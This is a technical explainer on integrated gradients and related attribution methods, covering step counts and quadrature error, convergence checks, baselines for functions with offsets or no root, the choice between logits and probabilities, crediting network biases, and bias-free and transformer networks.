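When the slopes are taken at the middle of each step and vary smoothly enough, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m², where m is the number of steps. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this midpoint rule to simulations with many interacting agents and tests it against an exact formula. In an experiment with 10,000 agents, increasing the steps from 5 to 300 reduced the relative error from 0.4% to about 0.0001%. Using 60 times as many steps made the error about 3,600 times smaller, consistent with 1/m².

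The midpoint rule loses this advantage when the function has a kink. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), on the path from 0 to 2, the slope drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1. Four midpoint steps give the exact attribution of 1, because two points fall on each side of the kink. With five steps, the third point lands on the kink, where software usually computes a slope of 0, and the attribution is 0.8. When the number of steps m is odd, the error is 1/m, so it shrinks no faster than with slopes taken at the ends of the steps.

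Another way to reduce the error is to choose the points more carefully. Gauss-Legendre quadrature places and weights m points so that the result is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed a network to suit this rule by replacing ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned. Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so a network with four blocks has degree at most 16 and its slopes have degree at most 15. Eight points are therefore enough, and in the experiments they reduced the error to the limit set by rounding. The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard network's on all five benchmarks. The guarantee does not cover networks with ReLU or attention, or probabilities in place of logits.

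For an ordinary network, placing more points where the slopes change quickly can at least reduce the error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) selects the points once for a whole dataset instead of spacing them evenly. This lowered the error for every attribution method and number of points tested. It helped noticeably with a method whose path gradually unblurs the image, because the slopes change rapidly when the picture becomes recognisable.

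### How many steps users take

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of F(x) − F(x'). Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear. They advised developers to check the difference between the two values and add steps if it was too large.

Recent papers use a wider range of step counts. In *GNN-VIEW*, four steps recovered 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature for one hurricane, but the error varied so much between predictions that the researchers suggest eight. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes 200 steps from a black baseline as standard practice for image models. Language models often need more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares nine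 settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. Results for Falcon, Llama and Mistral stabilized at around 500 steps, while those for Qwen varied more and the researchers used 1,000.

The number of steps needed can also differ between cases for the same model. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) explains predictions about porous crystals. With 256 steps, between 96.4% and 98.8% of cases came within 5%, depending on the model and method. With 512 steps, more than 99% did in every combination. *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 steps for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the five difficult ones. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every baseline used 2,048 steps.

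### What the convergence check can detect

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, and this is now the usual convergence check. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap between the two equals the numerical error in the total. Individual attributions can have larger errors, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum.

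For F(x) = x1² − x2², with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the exact attributions are 4 and −4. Approximating them with ten steps, using the slope at the end of each step, gives 4.4 and −4.4. Both are wrong by 10%, but they still sum to zero, which is the change in F, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error. Doubling the number of steps does, because the attributions change to 4.2 and −4.2.

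*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) checks individual attributions by comparing the results from 16 and 32 Gauss-Legendre points. If they differ by more than about 0.1% of their combined size, the researchers increase the number of points to 64 or 128. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides a network's output among the routes through its layers, also checks the individual contributions. For 1,012 images of the digit 3, the error in the total was below 1% of the change in output even at the smallest step counts. The researchers used 64 steps, at which the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

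Some newer methods make the total exact by construction, so the check always finds zero error. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a language model's output probability among its layers by moving along a path from each layer's internal state to the next. It credits each step with the observed change in output instead of the slope times the distance, so the steps add up to the full difference no matter how many there are. Each section of the path belongs to one layer, so every layer's share is exact as well.

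The shares are less certain when several inputs change at once. Myana and colleagues also start from the observed change in each step, but they divide it among the pixels with weights that add up to 1. Any such weights, even random ones, would give the correct total, so a correct total is not evidence that the division is sensible.

The check is equally blind to a baseline that is not a root, because it compares the sum with F(x) − F(x') and not with F(x). More steps don't help, as the totals for x1·x2 at (2, 3) show:

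| Steps | Baseline (0, 0), slopes from the ends | Baseline (0, 0), slopes from the middle | Baseline (1, 1), slopes from the ends | Baseline (1, 1), slopes from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 6.06 | 6 | 5.02 | 5 |

With a baseline of (1, 1), the attributions' total approaches 5 as the number of steps grows. This passes the check, which compares the total with the difference between the output at the input, 6, and the output at the baseline, 1. With only two steps, and gradients taken at the end of each step, the total is 6. It matches the output only because the numerical error happens to equal the baseline's output of 1. With more steps, the total moves back toward 5.

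A strict tolerance doesn't help either. If a classifier scores the baseline at 0.5 and the input at 0.6, the attributions should total 0.1, and a 5% error in that total is 0.005. The residual, F(x'), is 0.5, a hundred times as large. The software computes F(x') for the check, so users who want conservation can read the residual from that number.

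## Functions with a constant offset or no root

Adding a constant to a function changes its output but not its gradient. Integrated gradients uses only the gradient, so for a fixed baseline the attributions stay the same while the output changes. Sometimes a different baseline makes the attributions sum to the output again. But some functions, such as the probabilities that classifiers produce, have no root, so no baseline can do this.

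### Why an offset gets no attribution

Take a function F, a constant c and a fixed baseline x', and let G(x) = F(x) + c. A constant has a slope of zero, so at every point

∂G/∂xᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

The path from x' to x is also the same for both functions, so each input has the same distance and average slope, and F and G get identical attributions. These add up to F(x) − F(x'), while the output of G is F(x) + c, so the sum equals G's output only if c = −F(x'). Among all the functions that differ from F by a constant, the attributions therefore add up to the output only for the one that is zero at the baseline.

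This argument doesn't depend on the path being straight, so it holds for every path method. The same conclusion also follows from two axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues adopt. Linearity requires the attributions for a sum of two functions to be the sums of their attributions. The dummy axiom requires an input that a function ignores to get zero. Integrated gradients satisfies the dummy axiom because, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, it then integrates a slope that is zero everywhere. A constant function ignores all its inputs, so they all get zero, and adding the constant to F changes no attribution. Any method that satisfies both axioms has this limitation, whether or not it uses gradients.

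In a neural network, the offset is often the bias of the last layer, a constant that the layer adds to its result. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the small network w1·ReLU(w0·x + b0) + b1. The gradient at the input does not change with small changes in b0 or with any change in b1. Integrated gradients depends on b0, because b0 determines where on the path the ReLU switches on. If both weights are 1 and the path runs from 0 to 2, changing b0 from −1 to −1.5 lowers the attribution from 1 to 0.5. Changing b1 from 0 to 1,000 does not affect the attribution.

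Srinivas and Fleuret say the problem arises because a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters (D slopes and an offset), so a list of D attributions has no entry for the offset. Some methods add one.

### An offset of 5

Let F(x) = x1·x2 + 5. At (2, 3) the output is 11. The slopes are the same as for x1·x2, so the baseline (0, 0) again gives attributions of 3 and 3. They add up to 6, which leaves a residual of 5.

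If the inputs may be negative, F has roots wherever x1·x2 = −5. One of them is (−1, 5).

- On the way from −1 to 2, x1 rises by 3. Its slope is x2, which averages 4, so the attribution is 3 × 4 = 12.
- On the way from 5 to 3, x2 falls by 2. Its slope is x1, which averages 1/2, so the attribution is −2 × 1/2 = −1.

The total is 11, the whole output. The root (−5, 1) also gives a total of 11, but with a different split:

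| Baseline | F at the baseline | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (−1, 5) | 0 | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| (−5, 1) | 0 | 14 | −3 | 11 |

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (−1, 5) raises the attribution of x1 by 9 and lowers that of x2 by 4. This adds the missing 5 to the total, but the new attributions account for a different change in output, starting from 0 at a point where x1 is negative.

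Many inputs, such as floor areas, counts and pixel brightness, cannot be negative. With non-negative inputs, x1·x2 is at least 0, so F is at least 5 and has no root. A firm's output cannot be negative either, so a cost function has no root if it includes one of the lasting fixed costs that Mirman and colleagues discuss, such as the cost of bringing moon dust to earth.

### A lower bound on the shortfall

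Suppose that F never falls below some number m > 0 on the permitted inputs. Then F(x') ≥ m for every permitted baseline, and completeness gives

ΣᵢRᵢ = F(x) − F(x') ≤ F(x) − m

The attributions therefore fall short of the output by at least m, whatever the baseline. For x1·x2 + 5 with non-negative inputs, m is 5, so the attributions at (2, 3), where the output is 11, total at most 6. They total exactly 6 with the baseline (0, 0). Changing the path cannot reduce the shortfall, because the proof uses only completeness.

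By the same reasoning, if F is negative and never rises above −m, the attributions add up to at least m more than the output.

If a continuous function has no root on a closed, bounded range of inputs, such as pixels between 0 and 1, one of these two cases applies. A function that is positive at one point and negative at another has to pass through zero on the line between them, so a function without a root has the same sign everywhere. Because the range is closed and bounded, the function also has a value closest to zero, which gives m.

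If the input is unbounded, a function with no root can still get arbitrarily close to zero. For example, eˣ is always positive but approaches zero as x becomes more negative. Every baseline therefore leaves a shortfall, but we can make it as small as we like by choosing a more negative baseline.

### Which outputs have roots

Most models convert one or more raw scores into the output users see, and this conversion often determines whether a root can exist. In the table, z is a raw score, n is the number of classes, and logarithms are natural.

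| Output | Possible values | Can it be zero? | Value when every raw score is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, eᶻ | above 0 | no | 1 |
| Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ) | above 0 | no | 0.69 |
| Sigmoid probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | between 0 and 1 | no | 0.5 |
| Softmax probability | between 0 and 1 | no | 1/n |
| Log-probability | below 0 | no | −log n |
| Logit | any number | yes | 0 |
| Difference of two logits | any number | yes | 0 |

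Exponentials and softplus suit quantities that must be positive, such as rates. The sigmoid turns one logit into the probability of one of two classes. Softmax gives the probability of each of n classes by dividing e to the power of that class's logit by the sum of these exponentials over all n classes. Both are positive, so the probability is never exactly zero, although software may round it to zero.

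If a model's logit stays between −4 and 4 for all permitted inputs, its sigmoid probability is at least 0.018. The attributions for the probability therefore sum to at least 0.018 less than the probability itself, whichever permitted input is used as the baseline.

A logit or a difference between logits may or may not have a root, since a large final bias can keep a logit positive for every permitted input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a case in which a root is guaranteed. If a network has no biases and its nonlinear functions return 0 for 0, as ReLU does, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero for every class. With biases, the output is often still close to zero.

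An all-zero input to such a network is a root of every logit but not of any probability, because softmax turns n equal logits into n probabilities of 1/n.

### Many classes and two classes

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and describe a natural baseline as one where the prediction is neutral. With many classes, one baseline can meet both descriptions. If a classifier with 1,000 classes gives each the same probability at the baseline, every class scores 0.001. If an image then scores 0.9 for one class, the attributions for that class add up to 0.899, which is almost the whole output.

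With two classes, the same even split gives each a probability of 0.5. For an output of 0.9, the attributions then sum to only 0.4, leaving a residual of 0.5. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) proposes searching for the input at which the predicted probabilities are as even as possible. How close the probability at that baseline is to zero depends mostly on the number of classes.

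No baseline can remove this problem for all classes at once, because the class probabilities at any baseline add up to 1, and so do the residuals of the n classes. In a two-class medical model, a baseline with a probability of 0.001 for "ill" has a probability of 0.999 for "healthy". This baseline is nearly a root for "ill", but it is far from neutral because the model confidently classifies it as "healthy".

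*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) used a baseline molecule whose features were all zero and trained its models to give that baseline a neutral score of 0.5. Each batch of 99 training examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the baseline labelled positive and 33 copies labelled negative. The attributions then sum to 0.4 for a molecule that scores 0.9 and to −0.4 for one that scores 0.1, so the sign of the total shows whether the model predicts the positive or negative class. If the score comes from a sigmoid, this baseline is also a root of the logit.

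### Probability, log-probability or logit

The choice of output affects more than whether a root exists. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, prefer logits because of what happens to probabilities near 1. Their paper presents DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input. In their example, the logit is x1 + x2, a sigmoid turns it into a probability, and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT here:

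| Input | Probability | Attributions for the probability | Attributions for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | almost 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| (100, 100) | almost 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

Between the two rows, x1 doubles but its attribution for the probability halves. The probability starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5, so the two inputs share a total of at most 0.5.

The ranking of the inputs can change too. Suppose the logit is x1 + x2², the input is (3, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). The attributions for the logit are 3 and 4, so x2 ranks first. For the probability they are about 0.30 and 0.20, so x1 ranks first. The sigmoid is steepest where the probability is 0.5 and flattens as the probability approaches 1, so most of the increase in probability happens early on the path, when x2 is still small and x2² is rising slowly.

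The argument against attributing logits is that different logits can give the same probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, a two-class network with logits x1·x2 and 0 gives the same probabilities for every input as one with logits 0 and −x1·x2. At the input (2, 3), with baseline (0, 0), the attributions to x1 and x2 for the first class's logit are both 3 in the first network and both 0 in the second.

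Roots are just as arbitrary. Adding 5 to both logits of the first network gives x1·x2 + 5 and 5, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but (0, 0) is no longer a root of the first logit.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude from this that integrated gradients should generally use probabilities. They add that finding how an input affects the usual training loss takes only the gradient of the correct class's probability, whereas with logits it takes the gradients for every class. They accept that logits may suit methods whose gradients vanish near a probability of 1, but integrating along a path largely avoids that problem. Integrating does not help with the example from Shrikumar and colleagues, where the attributions shrink because their total cannot exceed 0.5.

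The difference between the logits of two classes avoids both problems. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so any two networks with the same probabilities have the same difference. In both networks above, the difference is x1·x2, and the attributions are 3 and 3. The difference has no upper bound, and its roots are the inputs for which the two classes are equally probable.

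With more than two classes, the user has to subtract either the logit of a chosen rival class or the average of all the logits. Shrikumar and colleagues use the average, subtracting each input's average contribution across the classes. Hentschel also attributes these centred logits, arguing that softmax is a fixed conversion that adds nothing the model has learned. Centred logits and probabilities determine each other, so an input that is neutral on one scale is neutral on the other.

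A neutral input is not always a root of the centred logit. Hentschel defines the neutral prediction of a classifier by how common each class is overall. If there are two equally common classes, both centred logits are zero at a neutral input. If one of the two makes up 90% of cases, its centred logit there is about 1.10, and the attributions omit that amount. Another drawback of averaging over all classes is that the centred logit of one class can rise when the model only makes another, already improbable class less probable.

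Log-probabilities are also the same for any two networks with the same probabilities, but their attributions can have a positive sum when the output is negative. A log-probability is zero only when the probability is 1, so a baseline close to a root is one where the model is already nearly certain of the class. If the baseline gives an even split over 1,000 classes and the input gives the class a probability of 0.9, the log-probability rises from −6.91 to −0.11 and the attributions sum to 6.80. This is the logarithm of 900, because the class has become 900 times as probable. With more classes, the residual at an even split is smaller for a probability but larger in size for a log-probability.

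*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses log-probabilities this way for language models that write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The function is the summed log-probability of the tokens the model has produced. The baseline is a layer's activations when the prompt is masked and the generated tokens stay in place. A prompt token's attribution is positive if the token makes the model's text more probable and negative if it makes the text less probable. The attributions are meant to measure the prompt's effect, so the baseline's log-probability does not have to be zero.

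Experiments have not settled whether to use logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses image classifiers with a planted trigger and measures how well attributions locate it. Methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, contrary to the advice of Lerma and Lucas. Methods in the CAM family, which highlight regions of an image using a network's internal feature maps, did better with probabilities. The differences narrowed as the number of classes grew. Locating a trigger tests which pixels rank highest, so these results provide little evidence about whether the sum of the attributions is useful.

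*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) helps explain why probabilities suit the CAM family. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM, one of these methods, highlighted the dog when it explained the logit for "tiger cat", but not when it explained the probability. The paper proves that Grad-CAM's heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. The improvement therefore seems to come from comparing classes, which a logit difference also does.

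A logit difference is the best of these outputs for users who want conservation from a classifier, because it can have roots and can be computed from the probabilities. However, most people find a logarithm of odds harder to interpret than a probability.

### When a residual matters

A residual does not matter if the user only wants to know which inputs contributed most relative to the chosen baseline. It also cancels when a user compares two predictions explained from the same baseline. If one customer's insurance premium is 500 and another's is 450, the sums of their attributions differ by 50, whatever the premium at the baseline.

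Attributions can mislead when they are expressed as percentages of the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of a molecule's prediction score, and the other pairs −3%. These percentages make sense if the baseline's score is close to zero. If the baseline scores 0.5 and the molecule 0.9, an attribution of 0.2 is half of the change but only 22% of the molecule's score, and all the attributions together make up 44% of it.

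In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) consider conservation crucial when a prediction has a unit, such as dollars or joules, because people may use the attributions to set prices or work out how much energy moves between parts of a system. If an insurer never charges less than 100, the attributions for a premium of 500 can sum to at most 400, so using them to divide the bill would leave at least 100 unassigned.

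The usual reply is that integrated gradients is meant to explain a difference. Sarpong and Commey say that most additive attribution methods aim to divide up F(x) − F(x'). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the same view when attributing a language model's logits, and describes the result as the change in output between the baseline and the actual input. Hentschel starts by asking why a model predicts F(x) instead of a neutral prediction, which for a regression model is the average outcome. On this view, the residual is F(x'), the output at the baseline the user chose, and it is correct to leave it unattributed. For x1·x2 + 5, the baseline (0, 0) fully explains why the output is 11 instead of 5.

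This reply is sound, and for many predictions a difference is more useful to explain. Letzgus and colleagues give the example of an item valued at 1,200 dollars instead of its usual 1,000. They also describe an auction with a minimum price of 1,000 and bids of 1,100 and 900. The seller gains 100 over the minimum price, and only the higher bidder contributes to that gain. With a baseline of 1,000 for both bids, integrated gradients likewise attributes 100 to the higher bid and 0 to the lower one.

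To explain a difference from a chosen reference value, however, the user has to change the baseline. Letzgus and colleagues write this difference as g(x) = F(x) − 1,000, where 1,000 is the reference value. Subtracting 1,000 does not change the gradient, so the attributions stay the same unless the baseline changes. They sum to g(x) only if the baseline is a root of g, an input for which the model predicts exactly 1,000. A root of F does not work, because g equals −1,000 there. If the model never predicts less than 1,050 for any permitted input, g has no root, and the attributions fall at least 50 short of g(x).

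## Where the offset can be counted instead

When the model's output at the baseline, F(x'), is not zero, integrated gradients leaves that amount unattributed. Users who need to account for the whole output can report F(x') as a separate number, which is the simplest option and leaves the attributions unchanged. They can also credit it to constants inside the network, train a network without such constants, or divide it among the inputs by a rule.

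### A separate base value

Explanations based on Shapley values usually include a base value, separate from the attributions. To compute the attributions, we switch the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and record how much the output changes at each switch. An input's attribution is the average change in output from switching it, taken over every possible order. For x1·x2 + 5, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the first switch changes nothing and the second adds 6, whichever input goes first. Each input therefore gets 3, as with integrated gradients, and the base value is 5.

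Sarpong and Commey write such explanations in a form that they trace to Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 work on SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based methods:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here φᵢ is the attribution of input i, and zᵢ is 1 if that input has its actual value and 0 if it has its baseline value. The base value φ₀ is F(x'). g equals the model's output at the baseline when every zᵢ is 0, and its output at the actual input when every zᵢ is 1. Integrated gradients fits the same form, so a user can add F(x') to the list of attributions without recomputing anything. When only some inputs have their actual values, g may not match the model's output. For example, with only x1 switched from its baseline value, g is 5 + 3 = 8, but the model's output is still 5.

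Many Shapley-based methods use a set of reference cases instead of one baseline and take the average prediction over that set as the base value. If that average were 8 in this example, the attributions would add up to 3.

The same calculation works inside a language model. *IG-Lens* attributes the change in a word's probability to the layers, starting from the average of a layer's internal vectors over the positions in the text. If the average vector gives the word a probability of 0.05 and the final vector gives it 0.80, the layers' attributions sum to 0.75, and the starting 0.05 is not attributed to any layer.

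When a base value is added to the attributions, the total equals the model's output for every baseline, even a useless one. For x1·x2 + 5 at (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives 5 + 3 + 3 and the baseline (1, 1) gives 6 + 2 + 3. Using the input as its own baseline gives 11 + 0 + 0, which explains nothing because both inputs get zero attribution. A base value is therefore informative only if the reader knows which baseline produced it and has a reason to compare the prediction with it.

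### Crediting the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret credit part of the output to the network's biases. For a ReLU network with inputs x and biases b, they prove that

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂F/∂bⱼ

The first sum multiplies each input by its slope, and the second does the same for each bias. All the slopes are computed at the input itself, so the formula needs no path or baseline.

To see why it holds, multiply every input and every bias by some k > 0. This multiplies the sums in the first layer by k, and the layer's outputs too, because ReLU(kz) = k × ReLU(z). The same happens in each later layer, so the final output becomes k × F(x). As k increases from 1, the output grows at the rate F(x). By the chain rule, this rate also equals the right-hand side of the formula.

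The saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has the form a − ReLU(b − x), where the biases a and b are both 1. At x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the function outputs 1.

- The input has a slope of 0, so it gets 2 × 0 = 0.
- The outer bias a has a slope of 1, so it gets 1 × 1 = 1.
- The inner bias b has a slope of 0, so it gets 1 × 0 = 0.

The biases receive the whole output, whereas integrated gradients with baseline 0 gives all of it to x. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that crediting the biases is better because the result does not depend on a baseline. But x then gets no credit for the output, the same problem as with the plain gradient.

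The split among the biases also depends on how the network is wired. The function x − ReLU(x − 1) has the same output as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), but its only bias is the −1 inside the ReLU. At x = 2, that inner bias gets the whole output of 1, whereas in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) the outer bias gets it. The biases' total is the same in both versions because it equals the output minus the inputs' terms.

For networks with other nonlinear functions, the two sums generally do not add up to the output. In x1·x2 + 5 at (2, 3), the input terms are 6 and 6 and the bias term is 5, so the total is 17, but the output is 11. Srinivas and Fleuret add "implicit biases", defined as whatever the slopes don't account for, which is −6 here. This makes the total correct for any function by definition, so a correct total is not evidence that the parts are meaningful.

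### From bias terms to a picture

A large network has too many biases to read one by one. But in an image network, a convolutional layer applies the same filter and the same bias at every position, so the contributions of one bias form a map that can be laid over the image. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these maps with the map for the input into a heatmap they call FullGrad. They take the absolute values in each map, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and add the maps together. After these steps, the heatmap no longer sums to the output. It also leaves out the biases of layers that have no spatial layout.

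They tested FullGrad in 2019 against integrated gradients and several other methods. In the first test, they took photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the network's output changed. FullGrad caused the smallest change, so it was best at finding unimportant pixels. They chose the lowest-ranked pixels because blacking out the highest-ranked ones had created edges that disrupted the network's output, and several methods then did no better than choosing pixels at random.

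The second test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. This time it removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the classifier on what was left. Accuracy fell most when FullGrad ranked the pixels, which suggests that it had found the most useful ones.

Integrated gradients, not FullGrad, did best when they repeated the first test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They suggest that MNIST suits integrated gradients because its pixels are either black or white and the removed ones become black. In another digit test, which involved turning an 8 into a 3, FullGrad did worse than the plain gradient until they stopped taking absolute values. All these tests measure how well a heatmap ranks pixels, not whether the bias terms explain the missing amount well.

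### An impossibility result

Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that a list with one number per input cannot do everything users want. Their proof concerns piecewise-linear functions, which follow a different linear formula in each region, as ReLU networks do. It uses two definitions:

- Weak dependence on inputs: within one region, the list stays the same for every x and depends only on the region's slopes and offset.
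- Completeness: some fixed rule can recover F(x) from the list and x. In a second version, the rule recovers F(x) − F(x') from the lists for x and x' together with the two points themselves.

This "completeness" is much looser than the usual one because the rule doesn't have to be a sum. Even so, the paper proves that no method can satisfy both properties for all piecewise-linear functions.

For example, with one input, the function in each region is a line, w·x + b, which takes two numbers to describe. Weak dependence reduces them to one number, so some different lines share the same one. These lines agree at one point at most, so no rule can recover both of their values from that number and x. The second version fails in the same way when x and x' lie in different regions, because the difference between the two offsets is lost.

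The squeezing step needs an assumption that is missing from the proof, such as that the list changes continuously with the slopes and the offset. Without one, w and b could be packed into a single number by interleaving their decimal digits, and neither would be lost.

Srinivas and Fleuret note two exceptions. In a ReLU network without biases, every offset is zero, so the slopes are enough. If x and x' lie in the same region, as they always do in a linear model, the offset cancels from F(x) − F(x').

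Weak dependence is a strange requirement for contributions, which weakens the result as an objection to integrated gradients. In the flat-pricing model, area contributes 100,000 to the price of a 50-square-metre flat and 120,000 to the price of a 60-square-metre flat. Both flats follow the same linear formula, so weak dependence would require the same number for both. Contributions have to vary with the input, so the property is better suited to sensitivities, such as the gradient.

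Their function with jumps is a better argument. When both inputs are above 1, it equals 3·x1 + x2, so it is more sensitive to x1. With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 10 to x1 and 6 to x2 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). It ranks x2 higher at the second point because most of the path there runs through the region where x2 has the larger slope. That ranking is right for a user who asks how the output rose from its baseline value, but it gives the wrong answer about what would change the output now.

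### Biases in relevance propagation

Relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network in proportional shares, must also account for biases. Letzgus and colleagues describe a bias as an extra neuron in the layer below whose activation is always 1. The bias then receives a share like the other neurons, but keeps it because it has no inputs to pass it to.

Suppose a neuron receives 3 from each of two inputs and has a bias of 5, so its value is 11. If the bias gets a share of that value, it gets 5 and each input gets 3. The inputs' shares then sum to only 6, so they are not conservative. If we divide the value between the inputs alone, each gets 5.5 and their shares sum to 11, so they are conservative.

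Leaving the bias out can inflate the attributions when the inputs' contributions have opposite signs. If the contributions are 3 and −2 and the bias is still 5, the neuron's value is 6. The contributions add up to only 1, so the rule multiplies each by 6 and assigns 18 and −12. If the contributions are 3 and −3, the rule divides by their sum, which is zero.

When the biases also receive a share of the output, the simplest propagation rule gives each input of a ReLU network its value times the output's slope with respect to that input. The biases then receive exactly the amounts in Srinivas and Fleuret's second sum. Letzgus and colleagues say that biases usually act as "unexplained" factors in such methods.

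### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, the scaling argument above applies to the inputs alone:

F(kx) = k × F(x) for every k > 0

Functions with this property are homogeneous of degree 1. Zero is a root of every such network.

Integrated gradients from zero then needs only one gradient. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives k × ∂F(kx)/∂xᵢ = k × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ, so the slope at kx equals the slope at x. The straight path from zero passes through exactly these points, so the average slope along it is the slope at the input, and the attribution is

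xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

For example, ReLU(2·x1 − x2) is 1 at (2, 3). The slopes are 2 and −1, so the attributions are 4 and −3, which add up to 1.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general version. If F(kx) = kᵈ × F(x) for some d ≥ 1, integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals input times gradient divided by d. The product x1·x2 has degree 2. At (2, 3), input times gradient is 6 for each input, so integrated gradients assigns 3 to each.

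Hesse and colleagues obtain such networks by removing the biases and training as usual. This works for networks built from linear or convolutional layers, ReLU and its close variants, and average or max pooling, as long as the output is a logit rather than a probability. They compared three image classifiers on ImageNet. Accuracy here is the percentage of images whose correct class is among the top five guesses, and the gap is the average relative difference between input times gradient and integrated gradients.

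| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases cost at most about 1.4 percentage points. The small gaps that remain come from approximating the integral numerically.

Integrated gradients needed about 128 gradient evaluations to converge on these networks, compared with one for input times gradient. The difference matters most when developers use attributions during training, for example to penalise a model for relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 this way would take about 130 times as long with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that samples its baselines, using 32 samples per step. On a small medical dataset,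 expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match their method and did slightly better with more.

A network without biases can represent fewer functions. Its output at zero is always zero, so it can't represent x1·x2 + 5 or an insurance premium with a minimum charge. Its output also grows in proportion when all the inputs are scaled up together, so it can't represent the saturated function. In an image classifier this proportionality can be an advantage. Reducing an image's contrast multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the top class stays the same, and the accuracy of the AlexNet without biases did not fall.

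The shortcut also requires a baseline of zero, whether or not zero is a sensible point of comparison. Hesse and colleagues warn that inputs close to zero will tend to get small attributions. They recommend first checking whether a given model can do without its biases. If a developer trains a new model to get conservative attributions, those attributions explain the new model, which may arrive at its outputs differently from the old one.

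### Why transformers are different

Removing the biases is not enough for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they contain normalization layers. One common type, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry, so it turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that all of RMSNorm's outputs lie on one fixed ellipsoid, whatever the size of the input. For an input of zero, the layer would divide by zero.

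Doubling the input of such a layer therefore leaves its output unchanged. A typical transformer block adds its result to the original vector, so when that vector doubles, one part of the sum doubles and the other stays the same. The whole network therefore isn't homogeneous of any degree, so input times gradient need not equal integrated gradients.

The zero baseline also causes a numerical problem. Software adds a small constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is one millionth, 96% of the change in the output for (3, 4) happens in the first thousandth of the path from zero. Integrated gradients with 100 evenly spaced midpoints would recover less than 1% of the total change.

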